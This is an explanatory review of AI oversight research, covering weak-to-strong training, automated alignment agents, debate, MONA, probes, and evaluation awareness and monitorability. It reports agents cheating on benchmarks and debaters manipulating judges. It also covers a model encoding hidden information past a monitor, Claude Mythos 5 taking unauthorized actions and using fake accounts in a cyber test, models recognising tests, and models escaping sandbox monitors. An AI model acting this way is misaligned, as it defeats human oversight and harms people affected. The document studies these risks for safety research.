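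One of their methods works out how far to trust each of the weak supervisor's labels. Suppose the supervisor prefers reply A, but the strong model gives A only a 20 percent chance of being better. On similar examples, the supervisor picks A 60 percent of the time when A really is better and 40 percent of the time when it isn't. (These figures are invented.) By Bayes' rule, the chance that A is better is

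(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.27.

The method therefore gives B the higher probability. If the supervisor were right 90 percent of the time either way, the probability would be 0.69 and the method would keep the supervisor's label. The strong model trains on these corrected probabilities, then helps correct them again. This method had a PGR of 0.78.

This was also the method that brought no significant improvement in the production test on Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's summary describes the tested method as the agents' most effective, but the technical post identifies it as this one, so nobody has reported a production test of the method that scored 0.97. The gain was only half a point, because the strong model's own preferences were too weak to correct many labels. In the example above, if the strong model had been undecided at 50 percent, the result would have been 0.6 and the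 supervisor's choice would have stood. The researchers suspected that they had asked the model in the wrong way, by making it choose A or B without reasoning first.

Transfer to other tasks went better. The agents' best method had a PGR of 0.94 on checking math and 0.47 on checking code, about twice the best human-tuned result on code. Their second-best method had a PGR of 0.75 on math but lowered performance on code. These figures are in one way stronger evidence than the original 0.97, because the agents could submit as often as they liked and so could tune their methods to the chat test.

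The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. On math, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the supervisor. On code, agents ran the programs to find out which ones worked. Agents also changed one prediction at a time and watched the score, which revealed the correct label. When the researchers closed one loophole, the agents found others. The team disqualified the entries it caught and concluded that anyone using such agents should test the ideas they produce on data the agents have never had access to.

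### Ten known failures

The August study followed that advice. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Opus 4.8 agents train small models out of ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception, flattery and helping with harmful requests. Five agents worked on each behavior for up to 48 hours. They tried to improve the models' scores on three to five benchmarks at once, and the researchers kept another benchmark hidden from them.

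The score for each benchmark was the share of possible improvement achieved. A model that went from 60 to 80 percent closed half the gap to 100 and scored 0.5. The researchers combined the scores with a geometric mean, which penalizes uneven progress. Scores of 0.5 and 0.08 give 0.2 rather than their ordinary average of 0.29, and a method that makes no improvement on even one benchmark gets zero overall.

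The top method improved scores on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. Methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they reduced bad behavior in most automated audits, where one model invents situations to provoke it. Separately, 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours each proposing methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues did not consider it a direct comparison. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference.

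The winning methods may have damaged the models' general abilities. The researchers rejected any method that clearly did so, but the test samples were so small that a method could lower scores by about ten points and still pass. Scores on following instructions fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Cheating was less of a problem than in April. A monitor confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents rerunning the same method in the hope of a lucky score, and none of those attempts became a reported result.

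Chen and colleagues also had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, write training data for a stronger one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had raised the stronger model's score on an automated audit to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released version. The best attempt used only about 2,400 examples. However, Sonnet 5 was working to raise that score, so the comparison may make its method look better than it is.

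This result is more practical than the April one, but it concerns an easier problem. The researchers chose failures that public benchmarks can measure, and explicitly contrasted them with scalable oversight and ELK. The agents needed those benchmarks to determine which methods worked.

### Hard tasks without clear answers

Leike reported much less progress where such measurements are missing. In *Alignment is not solved*, he wrote that Anthropic's oversight researchers had spent a good part of 2025 on "hard fuzzy tasks", difficult work such as judging whether a research plan is worth pursuing, where there is no clear-cut way to tell a good result from a bad one. He wrote that they "haven't really made much progress" and did not really know why.

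Leike's best guess was that the fuzzy tasks the researchers had labels for do not benefit from reasoning. When a model predicts which of two stories readers will like, for example, its first impression may be as good as its conclusion after a long analysis, so a critique or a debate would add little. Judging a complicated research plan might benefit from that analysis, but the researchers would need trustworthy labels to find out whether critique or debate had helped. If Leike is right, the lack of progress reflects the available tests more than the methods, and better tests would require the kind of reliable judgment that oversight research is trying to produce.

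He still thought automated researchers could make progress on alignment without solving this first, since PGR and automated audits already measure some of the work. But for models whose actions people no longer understand, he expected using current methods to feel like improving a score on a test "that you can't look at and don't fully trust."

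## How does Google DeepMind combine theory and experiment?

Like Leike's team at Anthropic, researchers at Google DeepMind lack a trustworthy test for the hardest tasks, and they use theory to help decide which methods are worth testing. Rohin Shah, who had questioned Christiano's use of failure stories, heads the company's AGI safety and alignment team. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) chose debate as their main method in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. Debate's mathematical properties let them study parts of the problem before superhuman AI exists, and language models can now argue well enough for experiments.

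### Amplified oversight

Shah and colleagues call their goal amplified oversight. They want a person's feedback on an AI's output to be as good as if that person understood all the AI's reasons for producing it and could reflect on the decision without limit. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) write that the team prefers this name because the more common term, "scalable oversight", can also mean checking a very large number of outputs.

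For example, if an AI writes a contract several thousand pages long, a critic model could point a lawyer to the few lines that look wrong.

The plan rests on five assumptions about how AI will develop:

| Assumption | What follows for the plan |
|---|---|
| Developers will keep using roughly today's methods | Work on systems that learn the way current models do |
| AI can surpass human abilities | Use AI to help with oversight, because people alone will not be enough |
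| Powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030 | Prefer methods that developers can quickly add to current training |
| AI may speed up AI research | Prepare to hand some safety research to AI |
| Abilities will not jump suddenly, given gradual increases in computing and research effort | Test methods on each generation, and plan only for the next several |

The last assumption separates this plan from Christiano's worst-case standard. A method that fails for some far more capable AI can still be useful, because the researchers expect to notice the problem in advance. Shah and colleagues would like theoretical guarantees but doubt these will be ready in time. They also know about ELK and acknowledge that some of an AI's reasons may be impossible to put into words, but their plan goes ahead without a solution.

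Google DeepMind's researchers want methods that score well on current models, but they also want a reason to believe a method will still work when people can no longer check the answers. They look for that reason in the theory of debate. For instance, the team's theorists helped develop prover-estimator debate to deal with obfuscated arguments.

The plan adds a second line of defense, rather than a guarantee, in case training produces a misaligned model anyway. The company would treat the model like an employee it doesn't trust, limiting what the model can access and monitoring what it does. A monitor that takes little compute would check everything and pass suspicious cases to a more capable one.

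### Debate with weak judges

Khan and colleagues' debates worked well when the debaters had read a story that the judge could not see. A superhuman AI would also reason better than its judge, so Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine tasks, only three of which involved a hidden article. They used 128 two-choice questions per task, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as both debaters, and tried four different models as the judge.

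When the judges couldn't see the article, all but the weakest did better after a debate than when they answered without help. All of them did best when they read the article. Debate also beat consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, but Kenton and colleagues considered consultancy a weak baseline because the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time.

Five tasks covered subjects such as math, logic and science, with no hidden text. Here the more important comparison was with the judge answering alone:

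| Judge | Accuracy after a debate, compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Lower |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if debate had no effect. Kenton and colleagues considered the middle two judges the most informative, since the weakest may have been unable to follow the arguments and the strongest was at least as strong as the debaters. They concluded that debate had little or no benefit on these tasks.

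They also let the adviser, or one of the debaters, argue for the answer it thought was right. On the tasks without an article, it chose correctly 84 percent of the time. Judges tended to believe a lone adviser whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued back, judges caught wrong answers much more often, though they also rejected somewhat more right ones. Developers might accept that tradeoff in training, because rewarding convincing wrong answers teaches the model to produce more of them.

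The researchers read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which the strongest judge chose the wrong answer. In 11, the judge made a logical error, often after the losing debater had pointed out the flaw. Better debaters would not have helped much in those cases. Longer debates also made no significant difference.

None of this tested the main theoretical claim, which is about debaters that have trained against each other until neither can improve. The debaters here were instead following instructions in a prompt.

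### Showing raters the evidence

Theorists usually treat the judge as a short computer program, but human judges may do better or worse depending on how an AI presents its help. Jain and colleagues studied this with people checking facts. They took 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers and built an AI that searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about it and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed.

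The AI's verdicts were right 87.7 percent of the time, compared with 80.6 percent for a majority vote of human raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 percent or lower, people were right 71.3 percent of the time and the AI 60.5 percent. Giving people those sentences and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

Jain and colleagues then showed raters different parts of the AI's work on these difficult sentences. The figures below are for individual raters:

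| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than without help |
| The same, plus reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Significantly lower than without help |
| Two opposing arguments, as in a short debate | No significant change | No significant change |

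Raters who saw the verdict along with the reasoning trusted the AI too much. Raters who saw only the evidence did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. When several raters with this evidence voted on each difficult sentence, overall accuracy rose to 91.3 percent. The short debate may have had no effect because raters ignored it.

In a later round, the evidence no longer helped raters from the same pool. They had more practice by then, and their unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. Seeing everything, including the AI's confidence, made them less accurate than working alone. A company that chose its rating tools based on the earlier results would have had to test them again.

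### Rewarding only plans that people understand

Amplified oversight is meant to bring the overseer up to the AI's level. In *MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) instead tried to keep the AI to plans that its overseer can follow.

Ordinary reinforcement learning favors an action that leads to high rewards later, even if nobody understands why it does. MONA ignores those later rewards and uses an overseer's forecast instead:

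- Ordinary training: reward for this step + expected rewards for later steps
- MONA: reward for this step + overseer's approval of this step

In one experiment, a model handled made-up loan applications in two steps. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, while a monitor penalized any mention of it. The model then approved or rejected the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70 percent of the time.

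Suppose each step is worth up to one point. An honest rewrite earns 1 point and leads to a correct decision 70 percent of the time, for an expected total of 1.7. A rewrite that hides the nationality in a code the monitor misses earns 1 point and always leads to a correct decision, for a total of 2, so ordinary training favors the code. Under MONA, the rewriting step earns 1 point either way, so training does not reward inventing a code.

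The models behaved as predicted. After ordinary training, the model described the same finances favorably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one, then used the tone to decide. The monitor did not catch this. With MONA, the model's decisions did not depend on nationality, and they were about as accurate as the financial information allowed.

MONA did not need anyone to detect the code, so it has some of what Christiano looks for in a method. Farquhar and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified model of the agent's incentives, an agent trained this way gains nothing by influencing its later rewards. They trace a similar idea to Christiano's 2014 proposal for "approval-directed agents".

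The method does not prevent cheating within a single step, such as flattering the user. It also requires the approval to come from a forecast. When the researchers based approval on the later decisions of a fixed copy of the model, the model went back to hiding nationality in its tone.

MONA may also make an AI less capable. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first thought was a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues wanted to understand this trade-off before developers might need MONA, but did not recommend using it for current systems.

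### Training with debate

Shah and Farquhar (2026) reported in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that most of the team's work on amplified oversight by mid-2026 was experimental work on debate, and that none of it had been published yet. In August, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) followed with *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, in which they trained the debaters, which the 2024 study had not done. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge supplies the reward.

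Google DeepMind's researchers used competition-style math problems so they could compare the judge's decisions with known answers. One copy of a Gemini 2.5 Flash model, called Alice, wrote a solution. Another copy, Bob, criticized it. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each exchange eight times. If six of the eight votes went to Alice, Alice's reward was 0.75 and Bob's was 0.25. For comparison, the researchers trained Alice without Bob and trained a model directly on the correct answers.

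| Training | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge, no opponent | 72.6% |
| AI judge, with debate | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between the other two methods, a gain of only about two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues considered it more important how accuracy changed during training. Without an opponent, Alice learned to fool the judge, so the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. When Bob argued against her, accuracy stayed near its peak. Developers could not tell when to stop training on a task with no known answers, so a method whose accuracy stays near its peak is much safer to use.

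Bob also learned to manipulate the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in the team's post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that Bob used bold type and capital letters and insisted that Alice's solution contained a catastrophic flaw. In early runs with no limit on critique length, Bob won almost every time and accuracy collapsed. The researchers fixed this by limiting Bob to 150 words, which may also have kept Bob from explaining subtle errors.

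The researchers found that word limit by trial and error, not from the theory of debate, and a stronger Bob might need a different one. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) calls debate training promising, but describes keeping debaters from exploiting the judge as an open problem.

### The turn to production models

The team's other work has moved closer to the company's products. Shah and Farquhar write that the team used to concentrate on conceptual approaches that might scale to superintelligence. It avoided Gemini's immediate problems because they took a lot of effort and "seemed poor analogies for future risks." A newer group, Deep Alignment, now works on such problems with the Gemini teams. For example, it studies how training on sample answers shapes Gemini's safety, and why simple ways of filtering those answers fail.

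Shah and Farquhar give three reasons for the change. They now think progress on current models will carry over to the systems that will greatly speed up AI research, because the two are probably similar enough. Choices made today may also shape later models, which may be happening with the readability of models' reasoning. And if progress is very fast, a near-future Gemini model may do the research that produces its successors, so that model has to be aligned.

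In a December 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Shah said his team had plenty of ideas, but getting them into Gemini was harder. The model has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements, such as speed and command of many languages, and a change that improves safety can unexpectedly harm any of them. The team therefore needed more people who would implement the obvious fix rather than look for the ideal one.

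Shah also described alignment research as looking at what goes wrong now, forecasting what will go wrong over the next year or so, and fixing it with fairly normal machine learning. This approach is close to empirical adequacy and fits his view of the risk, since he considers catastrophic misalignment plausible but has seen no convincing argument that it will happen by default. The reasons for Deep Alignment mostly concern AI that can speed up research. They give less support to the idea that lessons from Gemini will carry over to superintelligence, where the team still hopes debate will help.

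### Will debate keep working?

One critic of the 2025 plan wrote that no result on current systems could show that debate will work for superhuman ones. The critic did not expect lies to stay easy to refute, even if they are today. The critic also thought the plan was circular, because it needed debaters who already wanted to find the truth.

One of the plan's authors replied that the only goal debaters need is to win. The theorems describe games in which honesty is a winning strategy for sufficiently capable players, whatever their other goals. The author acknowledged that training may not find that strategy, and Bob's capital letters are an example of training finding a different one. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that both debaters must be trying to win, because models that were already misaligned could work together to fool the judge.

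Another critic worried about judges who lack the necessary concepts. In the critic's example, an inventor shows a company's boss a box that supposedly produces electricity forever. An employee objects that perpetual motion is impossible, but the boss knows no physics, and the inventor plugs a device into the box and it runs. Shah replied that a debate could break the employee's claim into smaller ones until it reached an experiment the boss could do. The critic answered that the case against perpetual motion depends on ideas such as entropy, and that no practical number of experiments can replace them.

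Shah did not expect the gap between debaters and judge to become that large. He wanted each generation of AI, once aligned, to help judge the next, which would keep the gap small at every step. The first critic also doubted this and expected each new model to be at best as well aligned as its judge. The plan's author thought a new model could turn out better or worse aligned than its judge, because a more capable model can also find more of the situations where its successor would misbehave.

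These replies depend on AI's abilities growing without sudden jumps. If abilities do grow smoothly, the August experiment is useful evidence about the next generation of models, and researchers can repeat it before relying on debate for the one after that. Someone who expects a sudden jump has much less reason to be reassured by the experiment, because the model that matters could be the first one on which debate fails.

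## Can tests on today's models stand in for superhuman oversight?

Google DeepMind can repeat its debate experiment on each new generation of models, but only with questions that people can score. The experiments at OpenAI and Anthropic have the same limit. Anyone who uses such results to predict how a method will work on superhuman AI is relying on four premises:

1. Today's supervisors and models resemble people and superhuman models in the respects that decide whether a method works.
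2. Questions with known answers resemble the questions that nobody can answer.
3. Models behave in tests as they would in real use.
4. A method that works when the supervisor is somewhat weaker than the model also works when the supervisor is much weaker.

If all four premises are true, oversight methods that work on today's models will also work on superhuman ones. AI companies already reason partly in this way. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) treats experience with the company's earlier models as one reason to think that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the models it covers. Two of the limitations it lists bear directly on the premises: models may recognize tests more often than the company believes, and their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

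### Mistakes that are easy to copy

Student models in the weak-to-strong experiments usually outperformed the models that supervised them, but Burns and colleagues identified two differences between the experiments and superhuman oversight that may have made this result too easy to achieve.

They called one of them imitation saliency. Large language models learn from text that people wrote, so they get far more practice at predicting people than at predicting a small model's mistakes. Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 examples and gets 100 of them wrong. A student that always gives the true answer matches 900 labels. If the supervisor is a small model and the student can predict only 10 of its mistakes, copying them raises the total to 910, which is a weak incentive. If the supervisor is a person and the student can predict 90 of the mistakes, copying raises it to 990. (These numbers are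 invented.)

The other difference is pretraining leakage. If a model has already read human answers to the test questions, training it on a weak supervisor's labels may only need to bring those answers out. Burns and colleagues thought it highly likely that their models had seen questions similar to the simple science questions in one of their tests. A superhuman model may know things that no person has written down, perhaps learned through reinforcement learning, and those may be harder to bring out. Burns and colleagues suspected that leakage inflates the results of prompting even more than those of training.

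They also checked their methods against correct answers many times during development, although they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks. Nobody supervising a superhuman model could tune a method that way.

To test how much these differences matter, Burns and colleagues suggested having third graders supervise the strongest current models and checking whether the results look similar. Children make human mistakes, which a language model may well be able to predict. But results can fail to carry over even between existing models. A method that Anthropic's agents had developed on small models brought no significant gain on Claude Sonnet 4.

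### When truth is not the most obvious pattern

Many of the benchmarks in this research are convenient in ways that real problems may not be. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, pointed out that truth is often the most prominent pattern in the data, that about half the examples are true, and that every question has an answer. They built datasets that lack these conveniences:

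| Challenge | Datasets | Real situation it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Some other pattern is more prominent than truth | Math solutions, one of which a character in the prompt agrees with; political claims; comments from news sites | People hold a false belief that the model knows well |
| Nearly all examples are of one kind | Computer commands that are almost all safe; math solutions that are mostly right or mostly wrong | Malicious code is rare |
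| Some questions have no definite answer | Math solutions mixed with political opinions | A research question is too vague or too hard for the model |

They tried unsupervised elicitation and easy-to-hard generalization on Llama 3.1 models. Easy-to-hard generalization means training on questions that people can answer in the hope that the result carries over to harder ones. Some methods, including the simple labeling loop that had rivaled ICM, used prompts. Others used linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. One unsupervised probe looks for a direction in that activity along which "yes" and "no" answers to the same question get confident, opposite scores.

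Adding a character who agreed with one of the math solutions lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense changed it by less than 2.

The political claims were a harder test. Each claim was either correct or incorrect and also leaned left or right. Although the prompt asked whether the claim was correct, every method except one type of ensemble (a combination of many probes) gave answers that matched the claims' political leaning better than their accuracy. The claims can be split into left and right as consistently as into true and false, and the wording of the prompt was not enough to determine which split the methods found.

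Lopsided training data gave mixed results. When every math solution in the training set was wrong, two standard unsupervised probes did at least as well as with balanced data. When every solution was right, they did clearly worse. For the computer commands, the researchers scored each method by how often it ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing would score 0.5. When at least 99 percent of the training examples were safe, only a probe trained on easy statements about which of two numbers is larger scored above 0.75. It scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama but 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter version.

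On the mixture of math and politics, some methods ranked the math solutions well, but none was much more confident about math than about political opinions. The researchers' March summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), reports that the labeling loop ended up marking every politically liberal answer as correct.

No method handled all three challenges reliably. Combining several predictors, or combining unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods, sometimes helped but did not solve the problem. The study did not test weak-to-strong training or methods that retrain the whole model. Some of the data was also artificial. Math problems and political opinions look so different that a few methods simply learned to tell them apart.

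Even with those limits, the results are strong evidence against the premise that questions with known answers resemble the rest, because the same methods had looked good on the standard benchmarks. Canavan and colleagues were most worried about silent failure. For example, a company might use unsupervised elicitation to catch an AI breaking the law in ways people would not notice. With no correct answers to check against, the company might not learn that the method had failed until something went badly wrong.

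### Who labels the lies?

A similar difficulty affects deception detectors, which are meant to predict when an AI is strategically deceiving someone, even if its behavior doesn't show it. To test a detector, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the field lacks such examples. They considered several workarounds and judged them valuable but insufficient on their own.

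Such labels are scarce because the same false statement can have different causes. A model that gives the wrong date for a contract may be mistaken, playing a role that the user asked for, or hiding something, and only the last is deception. Researchers can tell a model to lie and label the result, but a detector that catches lies told on instruction may miss others. Similarly, the detector in the 2024 study of RLHF by Wen, Zhong and colleagues caught planted misbehavior but not the kind that ordinary training had produced.

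### Models that recognize a test

It was fairly safe to assume that models behave normally in tests when they could not tell a test from real use, but many now can, at least some of the time. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of its recent models. In these audits, an investigator uses tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge model scores how far the model treats the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more out of 10 means that the model's belief that it is being tested appears to have shaped a concrete choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this belief changed the model's behavior.

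The size of the effect matters a great deal. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share r of real situations. In tests, it recognizes a share a of them and behaves well in all of those. The measured rate of misbehavior is then

(1 − a) × r.

If r is 1 percent and a is 0.43, testers measure 0.57 percent, and they could correct for the error if they knew a. If a is 0.99, they measure 0.01 percent. A model that misbehaves only when it is certain that nobody is testing it would score zero no matter how many tests they ran.

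Test awareness can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access and ran without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that it took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

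Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. The investigators therefore recommend that testers treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

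Newer models have behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The improvement could come from better training or from a greater ability to recognize tests. As long as both explanations fit the scores, the scores cannot show how the models would behave in real use.

One way to decide between such explanations is to read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes this as typical practice, with one AI agent reviewing another's actions and written reasoning. But in the technical report that goes with it, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures:

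- GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The earlier models in the test managed only problems of about 6 minutes.
- Recent models are better at leaving a specified topic out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.
- In the weakest of several simulated sandboxes, Claude Mythos 5.2 got out without setting off an alarm in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out. For earlier models the figure was under 15 percent. The monitor saw only the model's actions, not its reasoning.

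Mythos 5.2 refused to try to escape in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in roughly 16 percent of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps. The institute also had no data on how often models leave things out of their reasoning in ordinary use. So these tests mostly measure what models can do, not how often they would do it. But to rule out strategic behavior, a tester has to know that the model could not have reasoned about the test without writing it down, and that is becoming harder to establish.

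### Wider gaps between overseer and model

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent from deceiving it or escaping. They gave each model separate ratings as overseer (G) and opponent (H), using the Elo system from chess, in which

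P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

An overseer rated level with its opponent wins half the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9 percent of the time. The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, for which they used its score on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. They fitted lines to the results and used them to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 points above the overseer in general ability:

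| Game | Overseer's task | As general ability rises | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters stay level | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one secret killer in a group | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | Both sides improve, attackers faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Overseers improve, escaping AIs stay mostly level | 9.4% |

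Debate looks much better than the rest, but a judge picking a side at random would be right half the time. All four estimates fall far short of the safety standards in aviation and nuclear power, which Engels and colleagues took as their model. US rules, for example, call for an aircraft fatality rate below one in 100,000 per hour.

They also studied nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Google DeepMind hopes to do something similar by having each generation help judge its successor. Whether extra steps help depends on which side has the advantage when both are equally capable. Suppose the game favors the overseer by 400 points at equal ability, each point of general ability adds one point to either side's rating, and the final model is 400 points more capable than the first overseer.

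- In one step, the overseer's advantage disappears, and it succeeds half the time.
- In two steps of 200 points, each overseer keeps a 200-point advantage and succeeds 76 percent of the time. Both succeed 58 percent of the time.
- In four steps of 100 points, each overseer succeeds 85 percent of the time, but all four succeed only 52 percent of the time.

If neither side has an advantage at equal ability, a single step works best, but it succeeds only 9 percent of the time. Splitting the ability gap into two steps lowers the success rate to about 6 percent. So small steps alone do not make oversight safe. They help when the overseer starts with an advantage, but the risks of the separate steps still add up.

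The percentages are too rough to use as forecasts. The researchers prompted the models to deceive, and no model had learned to do so in training. Another language model narrated the wargames, and in 12 percent of its stories the person the AI was trying to manipulate was the same invented scientist, Dr. Anya Sharma. In the code game, more capable attackers were more likely to write backdoors that worked, but they did not hide them any better. Their advantage will stop growing once every model can write working backdoors. The estimates also assume that skill keeps rising in a straight line, although the researchers' own theory has it leveling off at some point. The experiments still show that researchers can measure which side benefits more from added ability, and can prefer methods where the overseer benefits more.

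### The case for relying on tests

Many useful claims do not depend on today's models resembling superhuman AI. For example, an experiment can settle whether a critic helps a certain judge find bugs in a certain kind of code, because the systems involved already exist. Burns and colleagues made a similar point about weak supervision, noting that it would be convenient right away if a model at GPT-3's level could supervise GPT-4 well.

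Failures can also be more informative than successes. Most experiments are easier than the real problem, so if a method fails in one, the failure needs a good explanation before anyone trusts the method with something harder. Current models were enough to show, for example, that a truth probe can end up tracking politics. But a method may also fail only because today's models are too weak to use it, as may have happened with the least capable judges in Google DeepMind's debates.

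Tests on current models should also become closer to superhuman oversight over time. In 2018, researchers had to use handwritten digits in place of arguments, but they now have models that can plan, write software and recognize when they are being tested. Google DeepMind's team no longer dismisses Gemini's problems as poor analogies for future risks.

Finally, if abilities grow smoothly, developers may only need to oversee the next model, and the premise about wide gaps matters much less. This is the strongest part of the defense, but it gives little support to the premise about behavior in tests. Among the Anthropic models that cheema compared, test awareness shaped the newest model's choices most often. If that continues, test results will become harder to interpret with each new model, even if each is close to the last in ability.

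### When experts are the weaker side

In some kinds of calculation, people may already be weaker than the models they supervise, so researchers no longer need a small model to play the weak supervisor. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in theoretical physics, each with an answer that a computer could check. A leading expert could typically solve one in about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, with web access and software tools, solved 49 of them for less than $3 each on average.

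Astra's score was lower at first because the researchers marked several of its answers wrong for differing from the specialists' solutions. When the specialists rechecked these problems, they found and corrected subtle errors in their own work, and Astra's answers turned out to be right. Training a model on the original solutions would have penalized it for correct physics.

This is partly good news for oversight, because the specialists could recognize their mistakes once a disagreement with the model prompted them to look again. Methods such as critiques and debate depend on people being able to do that. But if the model had made the same mistake as the specialist, their answers would have matched and nobody would have had a reason to recheck them. A model that has learned to imitate experts, including their errors, would produce many such matches.

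The benchmark also only partly avoids pretraining leakage. As far as the researchers knew, the answers were not public, though some specialists had used AI tools to work them out. Without web access, Astra still solved 46 problems, many of which rely on formulas from published papers. It had apparently memorized much of the literature, so it was applying methods that people had written down, even where the result was new.

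Chandra and colleagues add that a calculation comes late in research, after someone has chosen a theory, asked a good question about it and turned it into something a person or a machine can compute. In their experience, current agents do not share physicists' taste in problems and are not good at switching to a simpler, equally interesting problem when the original is too hard. They could not put numbers on these impressions. There is no answer key for whether a problem was worth solving, unlike for an integral, where a specialist can find a mistake and correct the key.

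## Did compute, employers and funding cause the split?

Christiano and his colleagues did most of their worst-case work at ARC, a small nonprofit, while many of the main oversight experiments came from companies with their own models and many chips. One simple explanation for the split is that researchers ran experiments where their employers supplied models and computing power, and did theory where they didn't.

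An employer could shape research in at least three ways:

- **Access.** Someone without a strong model or enough chips cannot run certain experiments, and so works on paper.
- **Selection.** People who already prefer theory leave the companies, and people who prefer experiments join them.
- **Product pressure.** Companies pay for work that improves what they sell, which favors methods they can try on current models.

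If access to models and compute were the main cause, theorists who gained it would start experimenting, and experimenters who lost it would turn to theory. If selection mattered more, people would keep their methods and move to employers that suited those methods.

### A theorist who had access

Christiano worked at OpenAI for about four years, so he had better access to advanced models than almost any other theorist. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session he held in the spring of 2021, soon after he left, he wrote that he had gone largely because he wanted to do more conceptual and theoretical work, and OpenAI wasn't the best place for it. He would probably have moved sooner, but Irving's departure had left him managing the alignment team.

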